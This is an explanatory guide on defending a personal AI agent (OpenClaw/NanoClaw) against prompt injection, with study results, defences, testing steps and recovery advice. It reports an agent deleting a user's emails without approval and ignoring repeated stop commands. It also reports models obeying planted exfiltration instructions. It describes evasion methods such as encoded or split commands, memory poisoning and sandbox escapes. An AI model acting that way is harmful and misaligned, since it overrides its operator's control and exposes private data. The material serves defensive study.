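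NanoClaw requires fewer decisions about isolation, but all sessions in an agent group can write to the same folder, including the group's memory. A hijacked session can therefore leave instructions for later ones, even though NanoClaw deletes each container when its session ends. The documentation recommends separate groups for different audiences. It also explains that blocking direct connections is optional because tools that can't use the proxy would stop working.

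### What independent tests show

Researchers have tested OpenClaw much more than NanoClaw. Suwansathit and colleagues found that early versions of OpenClaw's sandbox did not check for dangerous shared paths. An attacker who could change the sandbox's settings could expose Docker's control channel inside the container and use it to take over the host. OpenClaw now blocks such paths, along with folders that commonly contain passwords or keys.

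In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), researchers tried 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw. Every configuration stopped fewer than a third of the sandbox-escape attempts. The researchers attribute this to poor detection of the attempts and recommend operating-system isolation, such as containers. The result therefore supports using a properly configured container.

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared OpenClaw with two related, hardened platforms, NemoClaw and SeClaw. They planted marked credentials, ran 406 attack tasks with each of five models and checked where the markers appeared. Between 20% and 70% of attacks succeeded, depending on the platform and model. With GPT-5.4, moving from OpenClaw to SeClaw cut the success rate from 70% to 22%. Part of the improvement came from removing features,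 such as plug-ins bundled with skills, so operators lose some functions.

Claude Opus 4.6 was already near 22% on every platform, so hardening barely helped it. Malicious plug-ins succeeded every time on unhardened platforms, with every model, because they run inside the gateway. The overall rates don't show how often outsiders would get data, because the test also counted credentials that ended up in memory or a log file. The rates also come from comparing whole platforms, so they don't isolate the effect of a sandbox.

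NanoClaw seems to have had only one published outside test. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), researchers got an agent to open a connection through which an attacker could run commands and take data. The NanoClaw project replied in May 2026 that this was not a vulnerability, because the attack never escaped the container to reach the host. That fits NanoClaw's stated design, but an attacker could still take any client files an operator kept in the container. One test is not enough to show that NanoClaw is safer than a well-configured OpenClaw.

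### Three setups for the freelancer

The freelancer can combine these steps differently depending on how much she wants the agent to do. All three setups below run on her server and use separate accounts, a credential proxy and restrictions on who can message the agent.

| Setup | What the agent can do | Part of the lethal trifecta removed | Functions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail summaries only | Read forwarded mail and send summaries to her private chat | The way to send data out | Replies, calendar, web, group chats, commands, purchases, third-party skills |
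| Mail and calendar with drafts | Also write drafts and edit a calendar without guests | Sending data out without her | Automatic replies and invitations, web, group chats, commands, purchases, third-party skills |
| Full access | Use all its tools, within limits | None | Mail to new contacts, larger purchases, software downloads by command |

If the agent only summarizes her mail, it has a read-only token and no tool for sending mail or opening web pages. Each run starts with a fresh context and can't write to memory, so one hostile email can't affect the next day's summary, but the agent also can't learn her preferences. The main remaining risk is a misleading summary, such as one that calls a phishing email urgent. A link in the summary could also carry private data in its address, which would reach the attacker if she opened it. Some chat apps fetch link previews automatically, which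 could send the data without a click, so she should switch previews off or have the agent send plain text without links.

If the agent can only save drafts, it can prepare a reply to a new client, and she decides whether to send it. Some mail services combine the permission to save drafts with the permission to send, so she may need a proxy rule that blocks sending. Calendar entries must not have guests, because the invitations would go out by email. An email with injected instructions could still make the agent add a false appointment or put confidential details in a draft. This protection depends on her reading each draft and checking the recipient, which is harder when she is busy.

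The full-access setup keeps all 20 input-to-action pairs, while the drafts setup keeps four (two inputs and two actions) and the summaries setup keeps none. The earlier steps still reduce the possible loss under full access. The mailbox holds only a month of client mail, the agent can write only to approved recipients, and the card has a $50 limit. Commands run in a container without a network connection, so they can convert a file but can't download software.

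The browser is the largest remaining gap, because a recipient list doesn't cover web requests. Restricting it to a few sites would narrow the gap but make the browser nearly useless for research. The freelancer could instead run a second agent, on a separate gateway, that has web access but none of her private data. She would then remove web access from the mail agent and copy research results across herself. Those results could still carry text from a hostile page to the mail agent, but the agent could no longer send her data out by web request.

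The drafts setup seems the best starting point for her. It saves most of the time she spends writing replies, and a hijacked agent can't send anything while she sleeps. She can add other tools later, one at a time, if she needs them.

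## Stopping planted text from steering actions

Limits on access reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do, but they also remove functions the freelancer may later want back. Before she lets the agent send mail on its own, she needs to know how reliably any defense can stop a stranger's text from steering it. Developers have tried training the model to ignore planted instructions, using a second program to check what the agent reads and does, keeping untrusted content away from the part of the agent that plans, and having the operator approve risky actions.

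### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Developers can train a model on web pages, files and emails that contain planted instructions, rewarding it for finishing the user's task and ignoring those instructions. An operator gets this protection just by choosing a model trained this way.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers tried 72 indirect injections, ten times each, against models running in two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. With permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average against Anthropic's latest models and in 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

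Anthropic paid for this comparison, and the testers had developed the attacks against one of its older models, Claude Opus 4.7. Using those attacks could have favoured either company, because Anthropic's newer models may share the old one's weaknesses or may have been trained on similar attacks. The testers also did not adapt the attacks to each model, and defences tested against fixed attacks generally do worse once attackers adapt.

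*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* describes a test in which OpenClaw had to summarise a file containing a planted instruction to send the computer's environment variables, which often contain access keys, to an outside server. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 Max refused. Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 carried out the instruction, and GPT-5.3 Codex's behaviour depended on whether the researchers' defence filter was running. This was a single scenario, but the result is consistent with Irarrázaval's view that the training of Claude Opus 4.6 was an important reason why his agent Fiu never leaked its secret.

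None of these tests measured how many ordinary tasks the models still completed. Training could make them complete fewer, because a model that distrusts everything in an email might leave out the reference number that the print shop needs with its payment. Fiu had instructions not to reply to anyone, so its perfect record doesn't show how well it would have handled real clients.

Training is also least effective when the planted text looks like normal work, as in the message from "Dan" that fooled Varonis's agent. Training can teach a model to distrust hidden commands and forged system messages, but not which of the freelancer's clients really ask for a copy of their contract by email.

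### Detectors for text and for actions

A detector can check text before the agent reads it, or check a tool call before the software carries it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that does both.

The first part scans web pages, files and other tool results for attempts to take over the agent. When it finds something suspicious, it passes the text on with a warning instead of deleting it. This makes sense when attacks are rare. The freelancer gets about 21,900 emails a year from strangers. Suppose one in ten thousand is hostile and the detector wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones. She would then get about two attacks and 88 false alarms a year. If the detector deleted everything it flagged, she would lose those 88 harmless messages, perhaps including some from new clients, to stop at most two attacks.

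The second part is a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous ones. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. If a file contains an instruction to upload a password file for "validation", the classifier receives a request to upload passwords, which the user didn't ask for, without that excuse or any justification from the hijacked agent.

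A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision on each action, and a slower check with written reasoning then reviews the flagged actions. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data theft missed (1,000 invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

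"Overeager" means the agent went further than the user wanted with no attacker involved, so the last column is the most relevant to injection.

If the freelancer's agent made 500 checked tool calls a day, the fast filter alone would block about 42 harmless ones, while both stages together would block two. A block usually means one more attempt, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user, or ends the run if it is unattended. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks fail for this reason.

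When the classifier missed an overeager action, it had usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" some proposed code, for example, doesn't obviously include permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic's engineers tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix they found outweighed the benefits.

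They later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that spent two weeks attacking it. The share of Apollo's attacks that got past it fell from 12% to 7%. In the Trajectory Labs test, no attack succeeded against the three Claude models that ran with these checks, but this adds little evidence that the checks work. If the 0.09% average success rate without checks covers the same three models, only about two of 2,160 attacks succeeded without them, so the checks had almost nothing left to stop.

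The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence that checking actions helps. OpenAI's automatic reviewer cut successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%, or from about 137 to 42 out of 720. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer, so the current figure may differ.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison calls 95% protection a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of getting past a detector, an attacker who had already hijacked the agent would have about an even chance of succeeding within 12 attempts.

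### Planning before reading

A model without tools can't do much harm, even if planted text misleads it completely. Willison (2023) therefore proposed an assistant with two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The first plans the work and can use tools, but only the second, which has no tools, reads untrusted content.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds labels and rules to this design. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains why they are necessary. Keeping the planner from reading an email protects the list of steps, but an attacker can still change the data those steps use, such as the address the agent sends a file to.

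Suppose the freelancer asks her agent to send the Northgate contract to the address in the latest email from Dana, her contact there. An attacker has sent an email under Dana's name. It contains the attacker's address and a hidden instruction for the agent to send every contract it can find.

1. The planner receives only the freelancer's request. It writes a short program that finds Dana's latest email, extracts an address from it, opens the contract and sends the contract to that address.
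2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and attaches a label saying that the text came from outside.
3. The second model reads the email and answers one question: which address does it give? The hidden paragraph can't make this model send anything, but the answer is the attacker's address.
4. The interpreter stores the address and gives it the same label as the email.
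5. It opens the contract, which has a different label because it came from the freelancer's own files.
6. Before sending, the interpreter applies a rule for outgoing mail. In this example, private files may go only to addresses that the freelancer typed herself or saved in her contacts. The label shows that this address came from an email, so the rule denies the tool call.

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
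|---|---|---|
| Email | Outside | The freelancer and the sender |
| Address | The email, through the second model | The freelancer and the sender |
| Contract | The freelancer's files | The freelancer and Northgate |

The demand for all the other contracts fails even earlier, because the program has no line that sends them. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can also ask the user to confirm when it finds a risky value. The freelancer would then see the unfamiliar address and could phone Dana.

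The same labels would be of little use in an ordinary agent, because once its single model has read the email, the email could have influenced anything the model writes. The software would have to label every later value as untrusted, and a rule that demands trusted values would then block every message, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out. In that paper's mathematical model, the separation guarantees that changing untrusted data can't change any value treated as trusted. Unlike a success rate, this guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is.

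However, it protects only what the rule covers. In an example from the same paper, the rule checks the message's subject and body but not the recipient's address, which comes from an untrusted email. An outsider can therefore choose who receives the message, though not what it says. The freelancer's rule protects her contract but is too strict, because it also blocks a genuine request from Dana if she has a new address.

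Agents also complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. The planner writes its program before any tool has returned anything, so it needs information in advance about what the results will look like. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested CaMeL on two sets of tasks and found that it needed a full description of every tool's output to complete a reasonable share of them. The researchers consider writing these descriptions a modest, one-time job, but it would be more of a burden for an OpenClaw operator, who may add a new skill every week.

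Some tasks don't fit the design at all, such as those whose steps are written in the untrusted data (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026). If the freelancer asks her agent to follow the instructions in a client's briefing, the planner can't write the program without reading the briefing. Sorting the mail into five folders would still work, because the second model only has to choose a folder for each email. A hostile email could make that model choose the wrong folder, but it could not start a payment.

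Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the design after two and a half years of little progress towards a robust solution to prompt injection. He also warned that it doesn't help people who combine tools from different sources themselves. Most OpenClaw operators build their installations this way. The freelancer would need a developer to rebuild her agent around CaMeL.

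### Approving by habit

Asking the operator for approval is the simplest defence to add. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a setting that blocks all commands on the host, allows only those on a list, or allows all of them. A second setting controls whether the software prompts the operator for every command, only for commands that aren't on the list, or never. These approvals cover only commands, so other tools need their own checks.

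Approval can work well if the operator reads each request, but people who see many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. It replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer.

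Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline over time. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers rejected.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so the freelancer might look more carefully at a prompt about her own bank account. Anthropic also used these results to justify replacing the prompts with its classifier. But the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain why the testers did worse as a session went on. If the freelancer did as well as they did early on, she would still approve about five in six of the injected commands that reached an approval prompt, and after 50 prompts she would approve 19 in 20.

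Permission prompts also slow work down. Business customers who use Anthropic's automatic checks submit about 25% more code changes, though the teams that switched may have been more productive anyway. Many users switch off the protection to avoid the interruptions, and 62% have at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands.

Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those users presumably wanted a different approach, but they had evidently read the plan. It therefore seems sensible for the freelancer to require approval only for a few consequential actions and to make each request specific. A request that names the contract and an unfamiliar recipient gives her something to decide, unlike the twentieth request to run a file conversion.

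When an agent works at night, nobody is there to approve its commands. If no approval screen is available, OpenClaw by default denies any command that needs approval. This is safe, but the job stays unfinished until morning. An operator can change this fallback to allow everything, which lets the agent finish the work but removes the protection while she can't watch.

### Summer Yue's deleted inbox

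An operator can also mistake an instruction to wait for approval for an enforced approval step. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The agent deleted hundreds of emails without her approval.

No attacker was involved. According to Yue, whose explanation Willison (2026) reproduces, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces a long conversation with a shorter version to fit the model's input. The shorter version left out her instruction to wait. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that the same workflow had succeeded on a small test inbox for weeks, which had made her overconfident.

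Yue's screenshot shows her using her phone to try to stop the agent. At 6:00 pm she asked it what it was doing, and she told it to stop three times in the next three minutes, but it kept running commands that deleted mail. She ran to the computer and ended the processes.

Her instruction was a request in the prompt, so it could work only while the text stayed in the model's input and the model followed it. In this case, compaction removed the text, but an attacker could also have planted an email telling the agent that the user had already agreed.

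When software enforces the confirmation, the model can still produce a tool call to delete an email, but the software holds the call until the operator answers. Compaction can't remove this check because it was never part of the conversation. If Yue's installation had asked before every command, the first deletion would have waited for her answer.

A list of approved commands might not have protected her emails. The screenshot shows the agent searching the inbox with a command-line mail program, and it probably deleted mail with the same program. If she had approved the whole program to avoid a prompt for every search, the agent could have deleted mail without asking too. A read-only login would have prevented the deletions whatever she had approved.

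After the deletions, the agent apologised and reported that it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory to show the plan, get explicit approval, and then act. That rule may last longer than an instruction in a conversation, but it is also only text, and the model can still fail to follow it. The freelancer can tell the two kinds of confirmation apart by asking whether the agent would still have to wait if every sentence about waiting were removed from its prompt and memory.

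This account depends on Yue's own posts, which Krebs on Security (2026) also reported. She hadn't fully worked out the cause. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she thought she might have missed one.

### Meta's Rule of Two

An operator who can't approve everything needs a way to decide which agents require approval at all. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple rule. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

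- it can process untrustworthy inputs (A)
- it can access sensitive systems or private data (B)
- it can change state or communicate externally (C), where changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't act without a person's approval or another reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. With B and C, the assistant reads mail only from trustworthy senders. With A and C, it reads mail from anyone but can't access sensitive data. With A and B, it can read everything, but it may send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The freelancer's drafts setup is an example of A and B.

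The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more types of harm.

| Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Added by the Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Untrustworthy inputs | Nothing important |
| Private data | Private data or sensitive systems | For example, a shop account with a saved card |
| A way to send data out | External communication or changes of state | Deleting files, buying things, editing memory |

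An agent that reads strangers' mail and can delete the mailbox, but cannot send anything out, falls outside the trifecta. It still has all three of Meta's properties, so it would need supervision.

Meta's broader definition makes the rule harder to satisfy, because almost every useful action changes something. Meta concedes that the rule is hard to apply to background work, where human approval is "disruptive or ineffective", and much of what an always-on agent does is background work. The rule also doesn't prevent less serious results of an injection, such as a false statement in a summary.

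Persistent memory creates a loophole in Meta's limit, which applies to each session separately and resets with a fresh context. An OpenClaw agent could read a hostile email in one session, save part of it to memory and load that text in a later session that has access to private data and outgoing mail. Each session appears to have only two properties, but the planted text still reaches the second one. The freelancer should therefore treat memory as untrustworthy input if any session that reads strangers' mail can write to it.

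Meta writes that following the rule reduces the severity of the risks "deterministically", meaning the reduction doesn't depend on chance. This is true only if software blocks the property the agent is meant to lack. An agent that can send mail but is told not to in its prompt still has all three properties. The rule has no measured success rate, because it is a way to compare designs and not a product that can be tested against attacks.

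### Two defence systems tested on OpenClaw

The March 2026 study *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* tested several of these defences in OpenClaw by putting a filter between the model and its tools. The filter lets known safe commands through, looks for signs of hidden intent, compares each command with a list of risky patterns and blocks dangerous operations outside the sandbox. Under the strict policy used in the test, a person must approve anything of medium risk or higher.

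The researchers ran their 47 attack scenarios with each of six models, first without the filter and then with it.

| Model | Attacks blocked without the filter | Attacks blocked with it | Additional attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | 2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | 1 |
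| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1 |

The model contributed much more than the filter to the headline result of 91.5%. Across all six models, 156 attacks got through without the filter, and the filter stopped 18 of them, or about 12%. It stopped four of the eight attacks that Claude had let through, but only one of the 39 that DeepSeek had let through. An operator with a weak model would have gained far more by changing the model than by adding this filter.

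The filter misses commands that don't match its patterns. An attacker can encode a command or split it into steps that each look harmless, since the filter checks each tool call separately. DeepSeek carried out all three encoded attacks with the filter running. Three models had obeyed the planted instruction in the summarised file, and the filter didn't stop any of them.

The researchers call their design human-in-the-loop, but they didn't test it with real people approving actions, which they left for future work. If operators approved dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did, the design could lose many of its 18 additional blocks. The filter adds less than 50 milliseconds to each tool call. The study doesn't measure how many ordinary tasks the filter prevents, and many of its scenarios put the harmful request in the user's own message, so the overall rates are at best a rough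 guide to attacks by email.

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines three layers of protection. The first is a skill with written security rules, which the model might not follow. The second is a plug-in that checks settings, records activity and looks for known threats. The third is a separate OpenClaw agent called the Watcher, which receives a live record of the main agent's work and can pause the main agent until the user confirms.

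The team tested ClawKeeper with the model GLM-5 on seven types of attack, with 20 cases of each. It stopped 90% of the prompt injections, while three other security tools for OpenClaw stopped 45% to 65%. For each of the seven types, ClawKeeper stopped 85% to 90% of the attacks.

The 90% success rate comes from 18 of only 20 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The team that built the winning system also wrote the cases. Its comparison doesn't include OpenClaw without added protection, so it is unclear how many of the 18 attacks GLM-5 would have refused by itself. A case counted as a success only if the defence left legitimate functions intact, but the team reports no separate rate for completed tasks.

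The Watcher improves on a rule in the main agent's prompt because a planted instruction can't simply uninstall it. It also seems to learn, as its success rate rose from about 90% to 95% while it processed 100 new attacks. But the Watcher is also a language model, and the record it receives includes the main agent's context, which may contain the hostile email. An attacker could try to write text that misleads both agents. Anthropic's classifier avoids this by never receiving tool results, but it therefore has less information about where a value came from.

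Running the Watcher on the same machine takes about as much computing power as a second OpenClaw agent. Running it on a remote server would give that server a record of the freelancer's sessions, including her clients' mail. In either case, if the Watcher requires confirmation for an action at three in the morning, the action has to wait until she responds.

### Whether safe deployment is possible now

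Experts disagree about whether defences like these are good enough. In February 2026, Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that people could already deploy a personal agent safely. Neil Gong of Duke University told the magazine that they couldn't yet, because good security policies are hard to define. Song's company sells agent security, which gives her a reason to be optimistic.

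Gong's objection matches the way several of these defences fail. When Anthropic's classifier failed, it usually identified the action as dangerous but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. CaMeL can enforce a rule about outgoing mail perfectly, but somebody still has to decide whether an address in Dana's email is acceptable. That depends on who Dana is, what the file contains and whether the freelancer was expecting a new address. The freelancer could decide in a few seconds when the case came up, but she would struggle to write a rule in advance that covers every client.

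Song's position is easier to defend for an agent with a narrow job. An agent that only reads mail and saves drafts needs few rules, and the mail service can enforce the most important one. If the model is also well trained, the remaining risk may be small enough for most freelancers to accept. Gong seems to be right about an agent told to deal with whatever comes in overnight, because the operator can't say beforehand which actions would be legitimate.

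## Testing an installation and recovering from a compromise

The drafts setup protects the freelancer only if the software enforces the limits she thinks she has set. She can test most of them without exposing real data.

### Settings, and the view from outside

OpenClaw's command `openclaw security audit` checks an installation for a long list of known mistakes. It reads settings and file permissions without changing them. The `--deep` option also tries to connect to the running gateway and scans the code of plug-ins and skills. The mistakes listed in OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* include a gateway password of fewer than 24 characters, an agent folder that syncs to Dropbox or iCloud, and open chat groups that can reach an agent that can run shell commands.

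According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the `--fix` option tightens file permissions and closes open groups, but it doesn't replace tokens, change who can reach the gateway or remove skills.

A clean result can be misleading. The deep scan skips files larger than 1 MiB, so it would not have read the padded file in one of the skills that Unit 42 found on ClawHub. If the scan can't connect to the gateway, the operator gets only a warning, and Huang worries that people will mistake a failed check for a secure gateway. Operators can also hide findings they have accepted, and the audit then always shows a notice that its output is filtered. An unexpected notice would be a bad sign, because a hijacked agent with command-line access could have hidden the findings. An audit of settings also can't determine whether the model would follow instructions in an email.

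The freelancer should repeat the test from her phone's mobile connection after every change to the network settings, especially if she moves the gateway into a container. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, a gateway in a container listens on all network interfaces by default, which may be why SecurityScorecard and Oasis Security disagreed about the default. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* recommends confirming both that a permitted connection works and that a stranger's fails. Without the first check, she could mistake a crashed gateway for a well-protected one.

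### Harmless instructions and fake credentials

The freelancer can plant an instruction herself to test whether planted text can steer the agent. The instruction should ask for something harmless and easy to recognise, such as a calendar entry titled with a made-up word.

1. Set up a second gateway with the same version, model, tools and permissions, but with a test mailbox, an empty calendar, invented files and no payment card.
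2. Send the test mailbox an email containing the marker instruction. For the web, put one on an unlisted page of her own site and remove it afterwards.
3. Start the job that would normally read the text, such as the hourly mail check.
4. Look for the tool call in the transcript. The agent's reply may not mention it. If the model attempted the action but a permission blocked it, record that separately, because the limit worked and the model didn't.
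5. Restore the original memory files and start a fresh session before the next trial. Otherwise one test can affect the next, as happened when Irarrázaval's agent became suspicious after several obvious attacks.

Some of the emails should read like ordinary client requests, since those were the ones that fooled Varonis's agent. A few should contain legitimate requests, because otherwise an agent that ignores every email would pass the test. She should also spread the emails out so that the email provider doesn't suspend the test account, as Google did with Irarrázaval's.

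The freelancer can use fake credentials to test for theft. Some security services supply cloud keys that open nothing but send an alert when anyone tries to use them. She can leave one in a file that the agent can read, then plant a request for that file. An alert means that somebody, or the agent itself, tried the key. The absence of an alert is weaker evidence, because a thief may copy a key and never use it. She should also search the test agent's outgoing messages, memory and logs for the key's text, much as Niu and colleagues did with their marked credentials. A fake key is also worth leaving on the real server, where it could reveal an infostealer or a hijacked agent.

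### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose the agent ignores the marker in all 30 trials. If the attack's true success rate were 10%, the chance of this result would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, but at a true rate of 5% it would be about one in five.

The usual way to state the limit is to find the success rate p at which n independent trials would all fail only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the highest rate compatible with zero successes at 95% confidence.

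| Trials, all without success | Highest compatible rate | Model fees at 8 cents a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | $2.40 |
| 100 | 3% | $8 |
| 300 | 1% | $24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $240 |

The fees assume the same cost per email as in Irarrázaval's test. The work of writing varied emails will probably limit her before the fees do. Each input-to-action pair needs its own trials. The full-access setup has 20 pairs, so 300 trials for each would mean 6,000 trials and $480 in fees.

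Even after 300 trials without a successful attack, the true success rate could be as high as about 1%. At that rate, two hostile emails a year would give about a 2% chance of at least one success, and 219 would give an 89% chance. Thirty copies of one email don't count as 30 independent trials, and the 1% limit applies only to attacks like the ones she wrote, not to ones an attacker has rehearsed. The result no longer applies once the model changes.

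A successful test attack is easier to interpret than a failed one, because a single success proves that the route exists. It is usually better to remove the permission the attack used than to reword the agent's prompt until the same email fails, which would mostly show that the agent resists that email.

### Two professional penetration tests

Professional testers examine the machine an agent runs on as well as its model. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report two penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agent products.

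The first product was an assistant that read bug reports on GitHub, found the faulty code and proposed a fix. It started when a project's owner put a special tag on a report. The testers had the source code and a separate copy of the system, but they judged that a determined outsider could have worked out much the same information.

Anyone who could write a bug report could influence the repair. When a false error message didn't match the code, the assistant often trusted the message, and planted instructions could get it to change its own copy of the code to match the message. The attacker could hide those instructions in formatting that GitHub doesn't display, so the report would look harmless to the owner, who would then tag it. The development team had treated the tag as consent to anything the assistant did next.

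The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some of those commands had little-known options for starting other programs. The testers used these options to open a remote connection from inside the container. From there they could reach storage holding copies of other customers' projects.

The second product let customers build and publish their own agents. Its language model identified one piece of code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. A debugging page ran customers' code without involving the model, so training the model would not have helped there. The container allowed unrestricted outgoing connections. It also kept files from earlier runs, which could have exposed one customer's data to another.

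Existing monitoring raised no alarm in these tests because the actions came from trusted internal services. The freelancer's mail company also has difficulty detecting a hijacked agent, because the agent sends mail from her usual server with a valid token.

Eykholt and colleagues tested only two products and measured no success rates, so their results don't show how common these weaknesses are. The results do show that company reviews can miss the same kinds of mistakes researchers found in OpenClaw. They also suggest three checks the freelancer could add to her own test: whether she can see the hidden text in an email before approving an action, whether the container can reach an outside address, and whether she can find the marker test in her logs afterwards.

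### Logs that must exist beforehand

She may have little time for the last check, because the gateway deletes its dated log files after 24 hours, according to OpenClaw's *Logging*. If an attacker hijacked her agent by email on Friday night and she noticed on Monday, that night's log would be gone.

| Record | How long it lasts | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway log | 24 hours by default | Errors and chat channel activity | Anything older |
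| Session transcripts | Until someone deletes them | What the model read and which tools it called | Entries that an attacker changed |
| OpenClaw's audit ledger | 30 days, up to 100,000 rows | Which tool ran, when, and how it ended | Message text, file names and commands |
| Records at the mail service, bank and model vendor | Varies | Logins, sent mail and charges | The text that caused the action |

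The audit ledger records agent runs and tool calls by default, but the operator has to turn on message logging. If the freelancer's agent makes 500 tool calls a day, their start and finish entries take up about 30,000 rows in 30 days, well below the limit. She could see in the ledger that a command ran at 3:12 am, but she would need the transcript to find out what it did.

OpenClaw's *Audit history* warns that "Absence of a row proves nothing", because some messages bypass the ledger and a crash can lose entries. Anthropic gives similar advice about the network records of one of its products, and recommends also checking the connected service's log.

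Huang also points out that an attacker can alter local logs. A second machine should therefore fetch copies of the logs and transcripts every few hours. If the server sent them instead, it would need a login to the second machine, and a hijacked agent could use that login to delete the copies. They also need protection because they can contain passwords and client mail.

### Why a new password or a deleted email isn't enough

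Suppose a hostile email arrives on Monday night and causes the agent to save a note in memory to send new contracts to an outside address every week. On Tuesday the freelancer finds one strange message in her sent mail, so she deletes the hostile email and changes her mail password. But the note is still in memory, and many mail services let an app's access token keep working after a password change, so the agent can send the next contracts the following Monday.

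| What she does | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the hostile email | The agent reading it again | Notes in memory, scheduled jobs and changed settings |
| Change the mail password | New logins with the old password | App tokens, open sessions and forwarding rules |
| Revoke the mail token | The agent's access to the mailbox | Forwarding rules, and misuse of other accounts |
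| Delete the note in memory | That instruction | A scheduled job or skill that writes it again |

Replacing a token may not immediately disable the old one. GitLab's *GHSA-xmxx-7p24-h892* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.15. After an operator replaced a gateway token held in protected storage, the running gateway could keep accepting the old one until it restarted.

Changed settings may be even harder to notice. According to OSV, an earlier flaw let a hijacked model rewrite settings, including those that control where the software forwards credentials. An operator who put new keys into an installation with altered settings might be giving them to the attacker.

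### Recovery in order

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells operators to contain the problem, replace credentials, audit the installation and collect evidence for a report. It doesn't cover payments, forwarding rules, memory or rebuilding. The gateway log disappears so quickly that the freelancer should also copy the evidence earlier than the guide suggests, but if money is leaving her account, she should call the bank first.

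1. **Stop the agent.** She ends the gateway process and any program that would restart it. If she can't log in, she can shut the server down from the hosting company's control panel. Asking the agent to stop isn't enough, as Summer Yue's case showed. If the gateway has to run again during the investigation, OpenClaw advises limiting it to local connections and disabling direct messages in its chat channels.

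2. **Preserve the logs.** She copies the whole OpenClaw folder, including transcripts, settings, skills and memory, or has the hosting company take a snapshot of the disk. She should do this before running `--fix`, which changes files. The copy still contains the hostile text, so she shouldn't ask another agent with access to her accounts to summarise it.

3. **Revoke tokens from a clean device.** Her laptop may have an infostealer, which would copy the new passwords too. From a device that had no part in the incident, she signs out all sessions and removes the agent's access at each service. The list includes mail, calendar, chat channels, the model account, the gateway, the SSH key and every site where the agent's browser was logged in. She shouldn't put any new credentials on the old server.

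4. **Check sent mail, payments and forwarding rules.** A forwarding rule runs at the mail company, so it keeps working with the agent switched off. She should also look at mail filters, recovery addresses, deleted messages and calendar invitations with guests. On the card statement, a $3 charge deserves as much attention as a large one. If client data has left the mailbox, she needs to tell those clients and may have a legal duty to report it.

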